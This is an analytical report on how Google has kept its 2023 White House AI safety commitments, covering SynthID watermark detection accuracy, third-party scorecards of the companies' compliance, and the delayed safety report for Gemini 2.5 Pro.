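Independent evidence on SynthID consists mostly of individual cases. In July 2026, SynthID helped expose a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell. The watermark was still there after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared them across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. One case can't establish a detection rate, but it shows that the watermark can survive copying that destroys metadata.

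Outside testers have found more problems with the tools built around the watermark. In *Warning*, for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) tested Gemini with a real photo, an AI-generated image, a real video and an AI-generated video. In each of four chats, he uploaded one file, asked about a watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again. Gemini repeated its first answer in all four chats, so it failed to flag AI-generated files and wrongly flagged real ones. The error probably came from the chatbot, which had to pass on the detector's result. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's retest appeared to confirm this.

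Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, and a real photo retouched with an AI tool could correctly receive that label. But Google acknowledges in its FAQ that in very rare cases the system can detect a watermark that was never there.

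### What a verdict tells the user

A missing watermark does not show that a person made the content. The file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or that didn't yet use it when the file was made. Heavy editing may have damaged the signal, or an AI edit may have been too small to mark. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, explains that the tool can only find a watermark and cannot distinguish AI-generated content from other content. Google's portal carries a similar warning, "This is not a general AI detector," but not everyone will read it. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argued that such tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content that appears genuine.

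A positive result is much stronger evidence, but its reliability depends on how many of the images people check are marked. As an illustration, suppose users check 100,000 images, and the detector misses a share m = 10% of watermarks and raises a false alarm on a share f = 0.1% of unmarked images. If a share s of the images is marked, the share of positive results that are correct is s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f).

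| Share of images marked | Watermarks found | False alarms | Positive verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 90 | 99% |
| 1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The detector is equally good in every row. When marked images are rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate produces as many false alarms as correct detections, because there are so many unmarked images. People probably upload pictures they already suspect, so most checks would fall nearer the top of the table.

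The same example shows that a clean result can be weak evidence that an image isn't AI-generated. The middle row has 1,000 marked images. If another 10,000 of the images came from AI generators that don't use SynthID, 11% of all the images would be AI-generated. Among the 99,001 that come back clean, the share would be about 10% (10,090 images).

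## How outside assessors judged Google's record

### Google's own account

Google published the first assessment of its record, an undated self-assessment, in the second half of 2023. It lists what the company had done under each of the White House's three headings.

Google's lists mostly describe activities. Their figures count people at events, conversations with a model and dollars for researchers, and none is a safety test result. Under information sharing, Google includes a kiosk about safety and its Bard chatbot at a conference of state legislators. Commitments 3 and 4 share one list, which mentions internal controls on the confidentiality and integrity of models but not insider threats. That list also includes Google's part in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US defence research agency's contest for using AI to find and fix software flaws. That work is useful, but the fourth commitment is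 about flaws in the companies' own AI systems.

Google addressed commitments 6, 7 and 8 in a single list, so it is hard to tell what it was claiming about the sixth, the promise to report on each significant new model. Google wrote that it was publishing "regular reports" on its models' capabilities, limitations and proper uses, but its most recent example was a midyear update on its AI Principles, which covers company policy rather than a model. The rest of the list includes a paper on red-teaming, grants to think tanks, and research on breast cancer, floods, aircraft contrails, nuclear fusion and proteins. But Google had probably not yet released a model that the commitment covered, since the first Gemini models came out in December 2023.

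In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) complained that companies' progress statements were often vague and came without proof. The example they quoted, about "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards", comes from Google's self-assessment. They preferred a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments alongside what the company has done to meet it.

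### The one-year review

In July 2024, a year after the signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that the companies had taken some technical steps, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting.

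That verdict covers the whole industry, so it is little evidence about Google. It is also based on short replies in which each company chose what to mention. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI and democracy, was harsher in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*. She saw some good practices in how the companies handled their own products, but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. Her standard is broader than the eight commitments, so a company could keep all of them and still not meet it.

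Transformer's review at the same one-year mark was more specific. It reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the first commitment mentions. Its only specific criticism of Google was its narrow bug bounty.

None of this showed whether the pledge had changed what any company did. Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the 2025 study with three others, and his colleagues have pressed this point. They recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, partly so that outsiders could compare what the companies did with what they would have done anyway.

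### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The study by Wang and colleagues is much more detailed than either review. It covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the White House text. They used only evidence the companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They searched by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents they had missed.

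Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which seems a bit generous. About 53% of the combinations received a point in the final scores, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, and they are probably right. With this much disagreement, a gap of one or two points between companies is weak evidence of a real difference.

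Google met 23 of the 30 indicators (76.7%). That put it third, behind OpenAI with 25 and Anthropic with 24, and one point ahead of Microsoft. The average score was 53%, and Apple had the lowest, 13%.

| Commitment | Google | Average of 16 companies | Indicators Google missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 67% | 35% | Coverage of all the listed risks |
| 2. Information sharing | 75% | 53% | Sharing with government |
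| 3. Model weights | 33% | 23% | Secure storage of weights; insider-threat programme |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | 50% | 34% | Setting up a bounty, contest or prize |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 92% | None |
| 6. Public reporting | 86% | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 100% | 55% | None |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

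Google scored above the average on every commitment, though the average for watermarking is inflated because companies that make no audio or images, such as Anthropic, received all four points by default, whereas Google had to earn them. Google was the only company with full marks on the seventh commitment. Only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Google received it because its team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches.

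Google missed points for different reasons. Its technical report on Gemini described red-teaming for weapons and societal risks but not for tool use. The report also described three kinds of external testing without giving the results. The point for sharing information with government required a lasting channel for information that is not already public, but the researchers found only conferences and similar meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic got that point for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

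### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the White House text mostly did not require companies to publish proof of compliance, apart from the sixth commitment. Google may well have a good programme for catching employees who try to steal model weights, and it would have sensible reasons not to describe it in detail. But a company with no programme at all could receive the same zero, so the low scores on weight security are hard to interpret.

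The zero for adversarial testing is more serious because Google had promised to publish its results. If it tested Gemini and kept the results to itself, it did not do what the sixth commitment describes. That would be a breach only if the model was in scope. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, which for Google they took to be Gemini 1.0, and did not decide whether it was more powerful overall than GPT-4. They could have chosen a newer model, since Google had released Gemini 1.5 and an early version of Gemini 2.0 before their cut-off date.

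The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. A full score on societal risks therefore shows that Google had taken at least one constructive step under each of the four headings, not that its products were safe for children or good for privacy.

### Testing the rubric

Google's bug-bounty score seems to reflect a mistake in the study's design. The White House text lets companies create a bounty or extend an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate indicators, so a company needed both for full marks. Google got a point for extending its existing programme but lost one for not starting a new one.

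Crediting Google with the missing point would give it 24 of 30, or 80%, the same as Anthropic, which already had both bounty points. This score for Google is a recalculation, not a figure from the study. Merging the two indicators into one would also leave the companies tied, with 23 of 29 each.

Other choices helped Google. Based on its list of references, the study appears to have awarded the points for reporting appropriate and inappropriate uses using documents about Gemma, Google's family of smaller models that anyone can download, even though it was supposed to be scoring Gemini. Google has a general policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI, so it would probably still earn the point for inappropriate uses with a better citation, but the point for appropriate uses is less certain.

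The one point Google received on weight security is also doubtful. The criteria required access controls specific to model weights, and the researchers denied Cohere the point because its controls covered cloud infrastructure in general. They gave Google the point for limiting access to staff with a business need, but the source appears to be a document on how Google protects its production services, so the difference in scores is hard to explain.

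The ranking also depends on how the points are weighted. Counting every indicator equally gives more weight to commitments with many indicators, such as public reporting, which has seven. If each commitment counts equally, Google's average falls to 72% and it drops to fourth, behind Microsoft. Restoring the missing bounty point would raise that average to 78%, putting Google second, behind OpenAI and just ahead of Anthropic at 77%. Google was clearly among the top four of the 16 companies on public evidence, but the study can't support a more exact ranking.

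Some of the scores are now out of date. Google's May 2026 testing agreement with the US government would presumably earn the government-sharing point, since similar agreements earned it for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found a related gap when it looked for formal systems for reporting serious incidents. In *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it recorded "No information found" for Google DeepMind, while OpenAI had described response plans with thresholds for escalating an incident.

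### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The study's evidence ends less than three months before the release that caused Google the most trouble. On 25 March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The release came without a model card, the document in which Google usually describes its safety tests.

Google's explanation was that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that a model card would follow at the full launch. But days earlier, as TIME later pointed out, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

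On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the lack of a report appeared to break the White House commitments and two later international pledges. They wrote that the model was almost certainly covered. Google did not answer their questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a "preview" version of the model. It was short (six pages in one press account, eight in another), with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document detailing particular tests. According to TIME, the document concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It also mentioned outside testers for the first time,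 without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

The dispute resumed on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its word. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that they wanted Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers for each release. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, but that the institute had received it only after its release on 25 March.

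The letter was about a different pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The background paper, PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, relied on two of those commitments. In one, the companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". In the other, they agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks.

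The second charge is much stronger than the first. For months Google did not say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked directly, and it answered only when the letter was about to be published. The first charge is weaker because Google said it had done its own testing before release, and the
 phrase "as appropriate" gives it a lot of discretion. PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of that commitment.

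### Whether Google broke the sixth commitment

The Seoul charges do not settle whether Google also broke its White House commitments. The sixth of these requires reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Gemini 2.5 Pro was far stronger than the 2023 models that define the scope, and Google was promoting it as its best model. Google labeled the release "experimental", but the text has no exception for experiments. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 that spring on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, but Google could hardly have said the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

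Google has a real defence on timing. One response from the AI safety community to the lawmakers' letter was that Google might not have broken any promise to publish, because neither the Seoul text nor the White House text requires a report on the day of release. This is correct as a matter of wording. When Fortune made its accusation, the model had been out for 15 days and Google had said that a report was coming, so the accusation of an outright breach of the 2023 text was at best premature.

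But the rest of the White House document strongly suggests that timing mattered. The sixth commitment begins from the idea that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". The reports must include adversarial tests of the model's "fitness for deployment", which are most useful to the public when deployment begins. The introduction says that companies must make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public, and it counts publishing test results as part of that duty. If there were no time limit, a company could publish its report after withdrawing the model and still claim to have kept its promise.

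The more sensible reading is that companies owe the report within a reasonable time, with launch day as the target. Some leeway is justified, because a strict same-day rule might lead safety teams to rush their tests. Google could have asked for that leeway openly by promising a report within, say, a month of each release. The risk of rushed tests is also a poor excuse in this case, because Google said it had already finished the tests, which left only the write-up.

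On this reading, Google failed to serve the purpose of the sixth commitment for about five weeks, while a very large number of people were using the model. The model card of 16 April did not do enough to fix this, because the commitment specifically calls for safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The document of 28 April came much closer to meeting that requirement. The delay was a serious lapse, but the commitment is worded too loosely for it to be a clear breach.

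Google's lapse was not unusual. TIME noted that OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and that xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments, had still not published one on Grok 4 more than a month after the model's release.

The British testers' late access also raises a separate question about the first commitment, which promised the use of independent experts. The commitment does not require the experts to work for a government or to finish before the release. Google probably complied if Apollo, Dreadnode or Vaultis had the model before 25 March, but TIME's account gives no dates for their access. Testing after release can still find problems, but the public is already exposed to them by then.

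### Reports on later models

Google's reporting has improved since then. It published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month the model launched. Google named the model's outside testers at launch, which met one of the lawmakers' requests. It had taken five months to name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The month of publication does not show whether people had the report on launch day. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its free users within days, so a report published in the same month could still arrive after most of them had started using a model. The Gemini 4 models are subject to the same test of whether the report was available on launch day.

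Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required such reports by the day of deployment. A prompt report on a Gemini 4 model would therefore be good evidence that Google was complying with the law, but much weaker evidence that it was acting on its 2023 promise.
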